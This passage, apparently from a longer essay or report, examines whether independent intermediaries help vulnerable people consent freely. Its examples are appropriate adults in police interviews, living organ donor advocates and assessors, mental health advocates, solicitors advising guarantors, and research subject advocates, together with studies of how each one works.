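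A lawyer's presence makes it even easier to keep quiet. Farrugia and Gabbert suggest that it may have affected how obliged the adults in their sample felt to act. Lawyers don't always object when something is wrong, though it is natural to assume they will. In four of the 12 taped juvenile interviews that Kemp and Hodgson examined, officers told suspects about the right to silence but also pressed them to tell the truth. One officer asked a juvenile to agree to tell the truth, and the juvenile said yes. A lawyer was present in all four interviews and did not challenge this.

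Lawyers also may not notice the problems that an appropriate adult is there to deal with. Dehaghani and Newman drew on nine months of observation at three criminal legal aid firms and interviews with 29 lawyers, and concluded that lawyers are ill-equipped to deal with a client's vulnerability. In 17 video-recorded interviews with juveniles in Belgium, which has no appropriate adults, lawyers often restricted themselves to legal help and gave limited emotional support. If an appropriate adult leaves everything to the lawyer, the client may therefore go without some of the support the adult was there to give.

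Some lawyers may discourage the appropriate adult from taking part. In *A help or a hinderance?*, Macdonald, Dehaghani and Smith (2025) report research with defence lawyers about autistic suspects, in which appropriate adults were described as a "double-edged sword". A lawyer who thinks little of the safeguard may not press the police to call an adult, and may sideline the adult in the interview or leave them out of conversations about the suspect's welfare. But a lawyer who values the safeguard can draw on the adult's knowledge of what the suspect needs.

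Macdonald and colleagues have generally found that lawyers consider family members more useful than professional appropriate adults. This preliminary finding is surprising because several researchers cited by Dehaghani and Newman, including Evans, found that relatives could be ill-prepared, inactive or combative. Lawyers may value what a mother knows about her son's autism more than a volunteer's knowledge of custody procedure. They may also find relatives easier to direct.

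These explanations have different remedies. Members of the National Appropriate Adult Network, which represents organised schemes, give their appropriate adults 20 hours of training, and better training could probably correct the mistake about voluntary interviews and make them more willing to object. Training would do much less about their ignorance of the case, which results partly from the law on privilege. Pierpoint proposed requiring a legal adviser as well, so that the appropriate adult could concentrate on welfare, which would at least make clear who does what. But most of the interviews in Farrugia and Gabbert's sample already had both, and the appropriate adults still missed more than seven interventions each on average.

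### How attendance affects a later judgement of the confession

An appropriate adult who does nothing can do harm if people later rely on their attendance. *Mock Jurors' Perceptions and Case Decisions Following a Juvenile Interrogation* (Mindthoff, Malloy and Höhs, 2020) reports two experiments that tested whether people do rely on it. Adults eligible for jury service read about a 15-year-old boy charged with murder, decided the case and answered questions about it.

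In the first experiment, with 435 participants, the researchers varied whether the boy had confessed voluntarily, confessed under coercion or not confessed at all. They also varied whether a parent, an attorney or neither had been with him during the interrogation. Participants were more likely to convict when a parent or attorney had been there.

The second experiment, with 673 participants, again varied the confession, and also whether the parent or attorney had prompted the boy to keep quiet or to speak. The advice had no effect on convictions, or on how participants saw the boy and his interrogation.

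This second result helps the critics at least as much as the first. The researchers had predicted that the adult's presence would raise convictions most when the adult encouraged the boy to speak, and they were wrong. Participants do not seem to have suspected that the police wore the boy down when he confessed after a parent told him to say nothing, or to have wondered whether he was ever free to refuse when a parent urged him to talk. With that many participants, the study could have missed a small effect but probably not a large one. Mindthoff and colleagues conclude that the adult's presence seems to legitimise the confession at trial instead of protecting the child.

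The experiments also give defenders some support. Across the two studies, participants convicted more often after a voluntary confession than after a coerced one, so they did not accept confessions uncritically. But the researchers had deliberately written the coercion into the case. A suspect who gives in easily may need very little pressure, which would leave a jury with less to notice. An independent person's attendance is probably most misleading in cases like this, because the interview also looks calm.

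### Whether real courts make the same mistake

There is good reason not to apply the size of this effect to real trials, particularly English ones. The mock jurors read a written account and filled in a questionnaire. They did not hear a tape, watch a lawyer cross-examine the officer or send a real child to prison. In England, a judge can also exclude a disputed confession before the jury hears it, and the accompanying adult has duties that an American parent does not.

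But there is some evidence that American judges reason in a similar way. Cleary quotes Kenneth King, whom she describes as a juvenile court judge, on how courts decide whether a child validly waived the rights to silence and a lawyer. King wrote that courts place "almost outcome-determinative weight" on a parent's presence when they uphold such waivers. He also thought that this makes the court's task easier, because a parent's attendance is easier to establish than a child's understanding. His remark is good evidence that judges treat attendance as a sign of valid consent, but it covers only waivers that courts upheld, so it does not show how often judges rejected a waiver even though a parent was there.

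English law is more mixed. Section 77 comes close to what the critics describe, because even a passive independent person removes the need for a warning to the jury. But Dehaghani and Newman cite cases suggesting that an appropriate adult may be unsuitable if they lack empathy, are vulnerable themselves, speak inadequate English or side with the police. Courts can consider this when deciding whether to exclude a confession, so attendance alone does not always satisfy them. However, for three of these four defects, Dehaghani and Newman also cite a case that seems to point the other way, and the four do not include silence by an otherwise suitable adult.

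They are more critical of how courts treat a lawyer's presence. In *Lewis*, the court allowed a solicitor's presence to make up for the absence of an appropriate adult. They think it misapplied the rules on unreliable and unfair evidence, because by then the Code no longer allowed a solicitor to act as the appropriate adult. In *Metcalf*, the Court of Appeal at least described what the solicitor had done for his client, rather than just noting that he was there. If courts always examined what appropriate adults had done, the second step of the critics' argument would be much weaker.

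The wider disagreement is about how much an appropriate adult's attendance should increase trust in an interview. If the adult's presence makes officers gentler, a jury is right to trust the interview a little more, and a higher conviction rate is not in itself a sign of error. The critics need to show that the extra trust exceeds what the extra protection justifies, but none of these studies measures both. Researchers could get closer by counting the missed interventions in real interviews, then playing the recordings to mock jurors and telling only some of them that an appropriate adult was present. If that information raised convictions as much in the worst interviews as in the best, the critics would have a much stronger case.

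The same concern arises outside the courtroom, for example when a lender relies on a certificate that a guarantor received legal advice. Cleary also worries that legislators may come to see laws requiring a parent's involvement as good enough, and so see no need to provide a lawyer. She prefers California's rule, passed in 2020, under which anyone aged 17 or younger must consult a lawyer before a custodial interrogation and cannot waive the consultation. But in Mindthoff and colleagues' first experiment, an attorney's presence raised convictions too, so a lawyer who sits through a damaging confession may also make it more believable. California's rule has the advantage that the lawyer speaks to the child before questioning starts, when there is still time to advise silence.

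## The case for an advocate with private access and power to stop the process

California requires children to consult a lawyer before police question them, but the lawyer cannot stop a child from confessing afterwards. Some people who design safeguards for organ donors think the person being asked needs a private conversation with someone who understands the decision and has the authority to stop the process or withhold an approval it depends on. Whether this intermediary is also present when the request is made matters much less.

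An appropriate adult in a police interview has only seconds to decide whether to interrupt the officer, but an advocate who sees an organ donor alone can ask about family pressure at length, think about the answers and object the next day. If surgery cannot go ahead without the advocate's agreement, the advocate also does not have to persuade a surgeon who thinks the donor is fine.

### Donor advocates in the United States

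A living donor has a major operation that does nothing for their own health, usually to help a close relative. *Health status of living kidney donors and attitude toward donation* reports that 92 per cent of donors in a German registry had given a kidney to a partner, child, sibling or parent. A reluctant donor may find it hardest to admit doubts to that relative.

Before the first living-donor transplant, the surgeon Joseph Murray assembled a separate team to care for the donor, according to *The Independent Living Donor Advocate*, 2015 guidance by Hays, LaPointe Rudow and colleagues. In 2000 a consensus statement by transplant specialists recommended that every centre have an advocate concerned only with the donor's best interest. Steel and Humar, in a presentation also titled *The Independent Living Donor Advocate*, note that the statement also called for the advocate to have a veto over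 the final approval. After a living liver donor died in 2002, New York State reviewed donor care and a federal advisory committee called for an advocate at each institution. The federal government made advocates compulsory in 2007, but left out the veto.

The current rule is in eCFR's *§ 482.98 Condition of participation*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations. Any programme that transplants organs from living donors must name an independent advocate, or a team of them, who does not routinely take part in transplant work. The advocate must know about donation and informed consent, understand how families can put pressure on a donor, and be able to discuss this with the donor. The rule makes the advocate responsible for:

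- representing and advising the donor;
- protecting and promoting the donor's interests;
- respecting the donor's decision, and ensuring that it is informed and free from coercion.

These duties conflict when an advocate thinks a well-informed donor is making a terrible mistake. The advocate cannot fully protect the donor's interests and also respect the decision, and the rule does not give either duty priority.

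Under CMS's *State Operations Manual Appendix X* (2026), which gives instructions to federal inspectors, the intended recipient should stay out of every discussion between donor and advocate. (CMS, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, approves transplant programmes for Medicare, the public insurance scheme.) The advocate can encourage the donor to ask questions and can advise delaying the decision at any point, but does not advise on whether to donate. If the donor backs out, the advocate must support them and, if necessary, intercede for them. An advocate who believes the programme is failing to protect the donor's rights can complain to a third party. The advocate may be employed by the hospital, as long as they work independently of the transplant team.

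CMS expects advocates to cover the recipient's likely outcome and any alternative treatments, but forbids them to discuss the recipient's needs. That restriction looks difficult to follow, because a donor who asks what will happen to her brother if she says no is asking about both the required topics and the forbidden one.

A programme must meet these conditions to get Medicare approval, and inspectors look at the records of at least three living donors on each visit. Hospitals therefore have a stronger reason to provide an advocate than English police have for calling an appropriate adult, because the police risk losing evidence only if a case goes to trial.

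Transplant hospitals must also follow the policies of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the national transplant system. The version published by UNOS (2021), which then ran the network, requires hospitals to check that nobody has induced, coerced or otherwise pressured the donor into agreeing. Whoever checks must ask about the donor's reasons and their relationship with the recipient. Hays and colleagues add that the network's policy requires an appeals process for disagreements between the advocate and the transplant team. An advocate without a veto can therefore at least take a dispute to somebody else.

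### What the advocates do

In *A National Survey of Independent Living Donor Advocates*, Steel, Dunlavy and colleagues (2012) tried to reach the advocate at all 201 US centres that performed living-donor surgery. They identified 175 advocates, of whom 120 replied. Most of those who named their profession were nurses or social workers, and about one in eight were clergy.

Steel and Humar's results suggest that many advocates were less independent than their title implies. Many took on the role because the transplant director or another manager asked them to, and about half combined the advocate's evaluation with another assessment of the same donor. When the researchers asked what "independent" meant, the answers ranged from not being a hospital employee to having no vested interest in the surgery, and one answer was "independent in my title only".

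Only a minority of the advocates could veto an operation, and some did not know that a veto was possible. When an advocate and the transplant team disagreed, the advocate had the final decision at some centres, while at others the team voted or a director decided. Some advocates had never had a disagreement, which could mean that the team was careful or that the advocate was compliant. A less reassuring answer in the survey was that no disagreement arises because the advocate abides by the transplant programme's rules.

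Private access also had limits. Of the advocates who answered a question about selection meetings, 39 per cent attended meetings that covered both donors and intended recipients. At these meetings, something a donor said in confidence could reach the recipient's doctors, and eventually the family. Hays and colleagues suggest discussing donors and recipients separately so that the advocate can leave. They also expect the advocate's findings to go to the donor's own medical team, and recommend telling donors this at the start, which is honest but may lead donors to say less.

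The survey is old, and advocates at about 40 per cent of centres did not take part. CMS has since revised its guidance to clarify the advocate's role, so practice may have become more uniform. But the variation in the survey shows that a rule can require every hospital to have an advocate without giving most advocates any way to stop an operation.

### Whether a donor advocate should have a veto

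Hays and colleagues concluded that the advocate should have a narrow veto. They argue that the advocate's main task is to assess informed consent, and that the operation should not go ahead if a prospective donor is unwilling, uninformed about the risks or at high risk of coercion. Other members of the team would usually agree, but when they don't, the advocate should be able to block it. The veto would cover only the advocate's findings about consent, and would leave medical and psychosocial suitability to the people who assess those.

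Opponents prefer a team decision in which no member's view outweighs the others. Other members of the donor team may know things the advocate does not, such as what the donor told a psychologist a month earlier. Hays and colleagues think that either system needs an appeals process and that intractable disputes are rare.

If disputes are that rare, an advocate would hardly ever use the veto, and opponents might ask why hospitals need it. Supporters usually answer that a team has more reason to address the advocate's doubts early if the advocate can block the case later. That is plausible, but Hays and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has data on how different models of advocacy affect donors.

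An advocate offers a more concrete benefit to donors who want to refuse, by helping them withdraw and decide what to tell the recipient. Hays and colleagues say that the advocate also assists when a donor wishes to be declared "not a candidate". The family may then hear only that the hospital has turned the donor down. In these cases, stopping the process carries out the donor's own decision and makes refusing much easier. An intermediary who only sat in on the family's meeting with the surgeon could not help in this way, because the advocate has to learn in private that the donor wants to withdraw, and someone at the hospital needs the authority to turn the donor down.

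### The independent assessor in the United Kingdom

The UK gives a public body outside the hospital the power to stop a living person's organ donation. The Human Tissue Authority regulates organ donation in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and assesses Scottish cases on behalf of Scottish Ministers under separate legislation. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, surgeons may not normally remove an organ from a living person for transplant until the Authority has approved the donation.

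The transplant team looks after the donor and decides whether they are medically suitable. A doctor then refers the case to the Human Tissue Authority, and an independent assessor interviews the people involved. According to the Authority's *Living organ donation assessments*, the assessor acts as its representative, not as part of the clinical team.

The regulations require separate interviews with the donor, the recipient, and anyone consenting on the donor's behalf. Human Tissue Authority guidance (2024) adds a joint interview. Seeing the donor alone gives them a chance to disclose pressure. The assessor can then compare the donor's and recipient's separate accounts of who first suggested the donation and what, if anything, the recipient's family promised in return. In the joint interview, the assessor can watch how the two behave together, such as whether the donor goes quiet or lets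 the recipient answer for them.

The American advocate, by contrast, concentrates on the donor and keeps the recipient's needs out of the conversation. An assessor who meets both donor and recipient is probably better at detecting a secret payment, but may find it harder to recommend refusal after meeting someone who may die without the organ.

The assessor looks for duress or coercion, and for evidence of a reward. A donor may want to help a sister, or feel guilty at the thought of refusing, and the assessor has to judge whether the donor is still making their own decision. Such feelings are not coercion, since otherwise hardly anyone could donate to a relative. The Human Tissue Authority (2023) also has donors sign a form confirming that they are not receiving payment or any other benefit. Someone who has agreed to sell a kidney would presumably sign it too, so the form is mainly useful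 for making the rule clear and lying riskier.

The assessor then reports to the Authority on any evidence of pressure or reward, and on any difficulty in communicating with the people interviewed and how it was overcome. The report also covers what the donor was told about the operation and its risks, who explained it, and whether the donor understands it and knows they can withdraw. The Authority considers the report and makes the decision. The Human Tissue Authority's *Policy for the assessment of living organ donation cases* (2024) sets additional requirements for certain types of case that go to a panel, including donations by children. A donor whom the Authority turns down can ask it to reconsider.

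The assessor has private access but no personal veto. This separation helps because an assessor with doubts can report them instead of confronting a surgeon they may meet again next week. The default also favours caution, since a transplant cannot normally go ahead without the assessor's report, whereas a police interview continues if the appropriate adult does nothing. But an assessor can still ask perfunctory questions and write a favourable report, and the Authority, which relies on the report, might not notice.

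### Mental capacity and mental health advocates

Some advocates can see the person alone but cannot stop the process. Independent Mental Capacity Advocates, created in England and Wales by the Mental Capacity Act 2005, are one example. An NHS body must normally instruct one before giving serious medical treatment to someone who lacks capacity to decide about it and has no suitable relative or friend to consult. The same rule applies before the NHS or a local authority arranges a long stay in a hospital or care home.

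The advocate can interview the person in private and examine relevant records. They try to find out what the person would want, consider whether there are other options, and write a report. Under the Act, the decision-maker has to take the report into account but does not have to follow it. The advocate can then challenge the decision, if necessary in the Court of Protection, which has the power to stop it. This strengthens the advocate's position, provided that they have the time and confidence to go to court.

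Independent Mental Health Advocates support patients under the Mental Health Act 1983, including most people detained in hospital. They can meet patients privately, explain their rights, and help them question a treatment or apply to a tribunal for discharge. The advocates cannot block treatment, and the hospital can often treat a detained patient without consent.

*The Right to Be Heard* (Newbigging and colleagues, 2012), an evaluation of this service in England, found that the patients who most needed an advocate were often the least likely to get one. Patients who did have one valued being listened to and supported, even when the advocate did not change the decision. People who had been in custody wanted similar things from an appropriate adult. This support is a good reason to provide advocates, but a patient can feel better supported and still be given the treatment they were trying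 to refuse.

The Mental Health Act 2025 deals mainly with access to advocates. Hospitals in England will have to notify an advocacy service about detained patients, and an advocate will then visit to find out whether the patient wants help. Patients will no longer have to ask for an advocate or rely on staff to refer them. The Act also extends the right to an advocate to voluntary patients in England. This is especially relevant to consent, since some of them stay only because they expect staff to detain them if they try to leave. The government planned to introduce the reforms in stages. They should allow many more patients to talk to an advocate in private, but the advocate will still have no power to stop treatment.

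### The guarantor's private meeting with a solicitor

In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), the House of Lords considered eight appeals involving wives who had put up their interest in the family home as security for their husbands' debts or those of their husbands' businesses. Some said their husbands had pressured or misled them. The judges wanted to protect such women without making banks unwilling to accept a family home as security. Their main safeguard was to require a private conversation between the wife and a solicitor.

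When a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, the bank should contact her directly, explain why it wants a solicitor to advise her, and ask her to choose one. It must send the solicitor the financial facts, including how much the husband owes and how much he wants to borrow. If he will not let the bank share this information, the transaction cannot go ahead. The solicitor then has to meet the wife face to face, without her husband, and in plain language:

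- explain the documents and what they could lead to, including losing her home or becoming bankrupt;
- discuss the size and terms of the debt, whether the bank could later increase it without asking her, and what she and her husband could afford to repay;
- make clear that she has a choice, and that the decision is hers alone;
- check whether she wants to go ahead, and whether she is content for the solicitor to confirm this to the bank or would prefer the solicitor to negotiate.

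A solicitor who merely thinks the guarantee unwise cannot block it. The solicitor should refuse to act further only in an exceptional case, where it is glaringly obvious that the wife is being grievously wronged. The private meeting happens because the bank has a strong motive to wait for the solicitor's confirmation. Without it, a court might later set the guarantee aside.

Critics object that the certificate protects the bank even when the advice fails. If the solicitor rushes the wife through the documents in ten minutes, the bank can normally still rely on the certificate, unless it knew or should have realised that she had not received proper advice. She can sue the solicitor for negligence, but she may already have lost the house, and she would have to show that better advice would have made a difference. Jurors can ignore a parent's or lawyer's presence at a confession, but *Etridge*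 gives the bank a legal right to rely on the certificate.

Many of the guarantors Belinda Fehlberg interviewed for *Sexually Transmitted Debt* (1997) felt that they had little real choice, and legal advice seldom changed their minds. A woman who believes that refusing would end her marriage, or close the business that pays the mortgage, already knows the most important facts. A solicitor can explain the risk well without making it easier to refuse. Lord Nicholls accepted in *Etridge* that a person may fully understand a transaction and still be acting under someone else's influence.

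Her interviews took place before *Etridge* set out these duties, so they do not show how well the present system works. Many wives who sign after hearing the risks are not victims and have reasonably decided to back a business that supports the couple. But a solicitor is less able than a donor's advocate to keep a refusal secret. A hospital can turn down a reluctant donor without the family learning that the donor refused, while a husband whose loan falls through after his wife's meeting with the solicitor will probably guess why.

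### When a veto overrides a willing donor

An advocate who can stop the process can also override the wishes of the person they are supposed to protect. Steel and colleagues asked advocates about a donor who understood the risks in detail, had the approval of the medical and psychosocial teams, and still wanted to donate. The advocate in this scenario thought surgery would harm the donor physically or psychologically. About half said they would not approve the operation. Published figures for the share who would approve it range from 20 to 29 per cent.

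This is paternalism in the ordinary sense, because nothing in the case suggests that the donor's consent was invalid. The advocates who refused put their view of the donor's welfare ahead of the donor's own view. Refusal can also harm the donor, who may have to watch a brother deteriorate on dialysis after a stranger decided that donating would be bad for the donor.

Advocates can also be mistaken. Steel and Humar's list of reasons for declining donors includes coercion and a poor understanding of the risks, but also psychiatric diagnoses and low socioeconomic status. When the survey asked which payments a recipient could acceptably make, only 65 per cent of respondents accepted replacing a donor's wages lost during recovery, which US law explicitly allows. An advocate with a veto and a wrong idea of the law could turn away a legitimate donor who could not afford six weeks without pay.

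Defenders of the veto can point out that nobody has an unconditional right to donate an organ. Surgeons already turn down willing donors for medical reasons, and most people do not see that as an insult to the donor's autonomy. This is a fair reply, but an advocate's veto differs from a surgeon's refusal to perform an operation he thinks too dangerous, because the veto stops other people from doing something that they and the donor all want.

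The narrow veto that Hays and colleagues propose is a better answer, because it would not have applied to the willing donor in the survey question. It might still be too broad, since it covers people at "high risk of coercion", and someone at high risk can still be freely willing. A power only to delay would do less harm when the advocate is wrong, because a willing donor could still donate later. But a recipient can become too ill for surgery during a delay, and in the *Health status of living kidney donors and attitude toward donation* data, 46 per cent of donors already thought that preparation had taken too long.

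The American Society of Transplantation made a related objection in 2019, when draft federal guidance would have required an advocate to interview every potential donor before evaluation began. It warned that the requirement could create confusion and barriers and might deter donation. An early interview serves its purpose if it deters people who were reluctant all along, but if it mainly deters people who can't take another afternoon off work, recipients lose organs for no benefit. The number of people who drop out does not show which is happening.

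### How to read a low refusal rate

According to a survey by Steel and colleagues, advocates seldom declined a donor on grounds specific to their role, such as coercion. A critic might conclude that advocates approve everyone they see, but a defender might say that hospitals and families behave better because they know someone will ask.

Perhaps few donors are under serious pressure. In the German registry, 92 per cent of kidney donors said the initiative was their own. About 4 per cent named the recipient and 3 per cent medical staff, and hardly anyone named a relative. Being asked is not the same as being coerced, so on these figures even a perfect assessor might refuse very few people. But all of the respondents had donated. They may not want to admit that someone pushed them into it, and the registry does not include people who felt pressured and backed out.

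Those missing people matter because most of the selection happens before an assessor signs a final report, and the most reluctant donors may have left by then. The American Society of Transplantation noted that the great majority of people who approach a transplant centre never complete the evaluation. Some are medically ineligible. Others presumably change their minds, and a few may ask the hospital to call them ineligible.

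Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 people under serious pressure come forward to donate at each of two hospitals. At the first, an advocate meets each person early and in private, and 30 withdraw quietly. The advocate blocks two of the remaining ten, and eight donate. At the second, the advocate asks a few routine questions at the end. Nobody withdraws, the advocate blocks the two most blatant cases, and 38 donate. Both hospitals record two refusals by the advocate, although almost five times as many people donated under pressure at the second.

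The timing of the interview therefore matters. Hays and colleagues say it should come late enough for the advocate to test the donor's understanding, but early enough to help them decide. In Germany, 88 per cent of donors said they had decided within three months, while preparation took more than six months for about 70 per cent. By the end of preparation, a donor meeting an assessor for the first time has probably been telling their family for months that they will donate.

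Hospitals would need to record everyone who comes forward, not only those who reach a final decision, to tell deterrence from rubber-stamping. The record should show when and why each person left, including those who asked the hospital to find them unsuitable, and hospitals would have to keep it from recipients. If advocates make it easier to refuse, withdrawals should rise soon after the private interview, especially among donors when someone else first suggested the donation. If advocates merely add paperwork, the dropout rate at each stage should stay about the same, or any additional dropouts should be due to the inconvenience.

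Differences between American centres would also let researchers study what happened when a centre gave its advocate a veto, including whether doctors started raising doubts about consent earlier. Researchers could also test the assessors directly, by having a second assessor re-interview some approved donors without knowing the first one's conclusion, or by asking actors to play donors who are hiding a payment or a threat. An assessor who approves nearly all of these actors is not an effective check, whatever the official refusal rate.

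Measuring paternalism would require following both people who donated and people who did not. Hays and colleagues list donors' regret and non-donors' psychological outcomes among their research questions. If many people blocked by advocates still wished years later that they had donated, but few of those who chose to withdraw did, that would favour private access over the veto. Banks could gather similar evidence with little effort by counting how many guarantors decide not to sign after meeting a solicitor alone.

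## Whether independent observers and advocates improve consent to research

Medical research is a good place to find out whether a third party helps, because researchers can randomly provide one to some prospective participants and not others, then test what each group understood, whereas nobody can randomly withhold appropriate adults from vulnerable suspects. However, the experiments have measured understanding much more often than whether anyone felt free to refuse.

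### What the rules ask for

US federal rules on research with people (45 CFR 46.109) authorize ethics boards to observe the consent process or have a third party observe it. They do not specify when a board should use this power, who should observe, or what the observer should do if the conversation goes badly. A board can therefore comply without ever sending an observer.

The international guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6, is more demanding but covers a narrower problem. If neither the participant nor their legal representative can read, an impartial witness should attend the whole consent discussion. The current version, E6(R3), allows the witness to attend remotely. A witness watching on a screen can judge the explanation fairly well, but is even less likely than one in the room to know whether a doctor or relative pressured the participant beforehand.

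In 1998 the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a US government body, proposed a stronger safeguard for people with mental disorders that might affect their decisions. An independent professional would assess their capacity to consent before they joined any study with more than minimal risk. Scott Stroup, a psychiatrist at the University of North Carolina, recalls in *Competency tool not excessively burdensome* (2006) that some psychiatric researchers thought this would discriminate against their patients and impede research. The concern about discrimination was reasonable, because many people with schizophrenia are fully capable of deciding whether to join a trial. But a researcher who wants to enrol a patient is not an ideal judge of that patient's capacity.

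### Research subject advocates

In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a liver disorder that diet and drugs controlled, and he did not expect the trial to cure him. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after high doses of a similar treatment.

The following year, as the government tightened its oversight of trials, the National Center for Research Resources (NCRR) introduced a new kind of intermediary, the research subject advocate. NCRR was the part of the National Institutes of Health that funded clinical research centres in hospitals and universities, and it required each centre to create the post, according to *Research Subject Advocacy* (Kost, Reider and colleagues, 2012).

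The title suggests somebody who sits beside the patient, but most of the official duties were about paperwork and procedure. NCRR's *Research Subject Advocates*, an extract from its 2005 guidelines, made the advocate responsible for developing policies on:

- reporting adverse events promptly;
- writing and following plans to monitor safety;
- approving and recording changes to the study and its consent documents;
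- keeping the research in line with the approved protocol.

The advocate also monitored the centre's work, recommended corrections and trained staff. Only one sentence in the extract asked the advocate to speak for participants, by conveying their views to staff "when appropriate". The extract did not require the advocate to meet participants before they signed.

The job varied in practice. NCRR let each centre set its own priorities, and by 2003 there were more than 100 advocates nationwide, according to *Human subject protection gets a boost with research advocates* (2003). Susan Margitic, the advocate at Wake Forest University Medical Center in North Carolina, said that some of her colleagues spent a lot of time in the clinic, observing consent conversations and interviewing participants to see whether they understood. She observed some conversations herself, but she also helped investigators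 write safety plans, checked consent forms for missing elements, kept her own record of adverse events, reviewed annual reports and organised workshops for staff.

Gelsinger's death partly justifies having advocates do compliance work. Somebody watching his consent conversation would probably have heard a clear and friendly explanation of a form that left out the monkey deaths. An advocate who had read the safety data and compared it with the form would have had a better chance of noticing the omission. But an advocate who spends the week on safety plans is not in the room when a frightened patient agrees to something because the doctor seems keen.

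NCRR had the advocate report to the principal investigator of the centre's grant instead of the centre's programme director or advisory committee, and thought this made the advocate independent enough of the people who designed, approved and ran studies. The advocate could therefore raise doubts about a study without going through its investigators, but still answered to the person whose grant paid for the centre.

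There is little evidence on whether independent observers and advocates improved consent. *Research Subject Advocate* drew on interviews with seven advocates and on their correspondence, websites and conference presentations. It concluded that the role puts into practice the principles of respect for persons, justice and beneficence. The advocates' accounts can describe the obstacles they face, but cannot show that participants understood more because of them. Kost and colleagues explain that in 2008 a consortium of newer research centres endorsed a different model, built on four functions that a centre's programme should perform. They surveyed centres about how they had put this model into practice. Such a survey can show whether a centre offers a service, but not whether the service made it easier for participants to say no if they wanted to.

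### The advocates in a schizophrenia trial

The CATIE trial (Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness) compared antipsychotic drugs in nearly 1,500 people with schizophrenia at 57 American sites over 18 months. Participants had to show that they could decide whether to take part before they received a study drug, but some might later lose that ability and be unable to reconsider sensibly. In *Evaluation of “Subject Advocate” Procedures in the Clinical Antipsychotic Trials*, Stroup and Appelbaum (2005) describe the trial's use of advocates, who were meant to give an objective view of whether such a person should continue.

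Stroup explained in *Competency tool not excessively burdensome* that the participant would ideally choose a relative, friend, caregiver or case manager as an advocate. Many people with schizophrenia have few such contacts, so some sites found volunteers from local advocacy groups or a case manager who wasn't involved in the research. The advocate was supposed to attend the consent discussion, learn why the person wanted to take part, and understand the risks and benefits. If investigators later thought the participant had lost capacity, they could ask the advocate whether it was reasonable for the person to stay in the study.

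Some advocates could apparently withdraw participants from research as well as give an opinion. In *Creative suggestions for getting consent from decisionally impaired* (2006), Susan Delano, who oversaw ethics boards in New York State's mental health system, said the advocate had authority to do this in certain circumstances, such as when the balance of risks and benefits changed substantially.

According to Stroup, investigators consulted the advocate when they themselves suspected a lapse in capacity, much as custody officers decide whether a suspect needs an appropriate adult. This dependence on investigators' judgment was the procedure's weak point. CATIE partly remedied it by having staff repeat a structured capacity interview during the trial, so they did not have to rely on their impressions alone.

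Very few participants seem to have needed the procedure. Stroup said in *Most schizophrenia patients able to consent* that participants lost capacity so rarely that advocates and repeated interviews "may exceed what's necessary", at least in studies with no more than the usual risk. The initial screening probably contributed to this. The capacity interview excluded fewer than 5 per cent of the people who took it, but researchers had already selected patients they thought were ready and had deliberately set a low pass mark.

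Stroup and Appelbaum also asked about the advocates' effects. *Competency tool not excessively burdensome* reports that more than a third of respondents thought the advocates had improved participants' autonomy, and a third thought the advocates had helped keep them in the study. Most saw no effect on either, and almost nobody thought the advocates had done harm.

These results are mildly discouraging, but there were too few real crises to show much about how well an advocate would handle one. The results are also opinions, and "autonomy" might have meant anything from understanding the form to feeling supported. Staying in the study is a particularly ambiguous benefit, because retention improves both when an advocate reassures a wavering participant and when an advocate fails to notice that a participant wants to leave.

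Stroup also thought that the advocates engaged families, reassured participants that someone was looking out for them, and reassured investigators that participation was reasonable, and that ethics boards and advocacy groups liked having them. Critics of the appropriate adult would be wary of the last two benefits, because an investigator who feels reassured may look less carefully.

### Extra conversation or an independent person

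Many people who consent to research do not understand what they have agreed to. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (2013), a systematic review, cites an analysis of studies published between 1961 and 2006, which found that 54 per cent of patients and research participants adequately understood a study's aim and 50 per cent understood randomisation. It also found that 47 per cent understood that taking part was voluntary and 44 per cent that they could withdraw.

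In 2004 Flory and Emanuel reviewed attempts to improve participants' understanding of research. Videos and improved forms had had limited success. The most effective method available seemed to be having "a study team member or a neutral educator" spend more time talking to each participant. This gives some support to using intermediaries, but if a member of the study team does as well as an outsider, the benefit comes from the extra conversation, and the outsider's independence adds nothing to understanding. Emanuel thought the evidence was thin. In *Study needed on consent process* he called for several rigorous studies of each method, which he thought would cost only a few million dollars.

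The 2013 review added 24 interventions to those Flory and Emanuel had found and included only randomised trials. The table shows its results. The pooled effect is the number of standard deviations by which people who received the intervention outscored those who did not.

| Type of intervention | Number reviewed | Share that significantly improved understanding | Pooled effect |
|---|---|---|---|
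| Video, audio or computer | 16 | 31% | About 0.3, not significant |
| Improved consent form | 22 | 41% | 1.73 |
| Extended discussion | 6 | 50% | 0.53 or 1.03 |
| Test with feedback | 3 | 33% | Not calculated |
| Miscellaneous | 7 | 29% | Not calculated |

The review's abstract and results section give different figures for extended discussion, so only the direction of the effect is reliable. Improved consent forms appear to work even better, but they did best in simulations, where nobody was joining a real study. Extended discussion worked better in real studies than in simulated ones, which makes it the more promising of the two for a patient with a real decision to make, though this is based on only six interventions.

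The individual trials don't suggest that the person holding the conversation has to be independent. In one, doctors treating cancer patients followed a checklist to make sure that they disclosed everything, and understanding rose from 62 to 74 per cent with no outsider involved. In another, an oncology nurse telephoned cancer patients after the usual consent discussion, and average understanding rose from 66 to 83 per cent. In a third, people with HIV had an additional talk with the doctor who was enrolling them, and scores hardly changed (60 and 63 per cent). The last two results could mean that patients learn more from somebody other than the recruiting doctor, but the three trials also differed in the illness, the questions and the length of the conversation.

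A trial of computer explanations suggests that independence is even less important. According to *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, participants did about equally well whether a person or an interactive computer character explained the form to them. Among patients with adequate health literacy, both kinds of explanation worked better than just reading the form.

An experiment in Florida in 1997 and 1998 came closest to testing a neutral third party directly. The researchers recruited people with schizophrenia or depression from treatment centres, and a comparison group from people waiting for jury duty, and analysed results from 227 participants. A research assistant played the investigator and read out a consent form for a trial of an imaginary drug. For some participants, chosen at random, a second assistant sat in as a facilitator. She told them she was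 there to help them understand, and stopped the reading after each of the form's 13 sections to ask them for the main points and invite questions.

The facilitator made no difference on average. Participants who had her help scored 81 per cent on a multiple-choice test, and those without it scored 82 per cent. People with depression and those in the comparison group did somewhat better with her help, but people with schizophrenia did worse. The researchers suggested that the extra person and repeated interruptions may have confused them.

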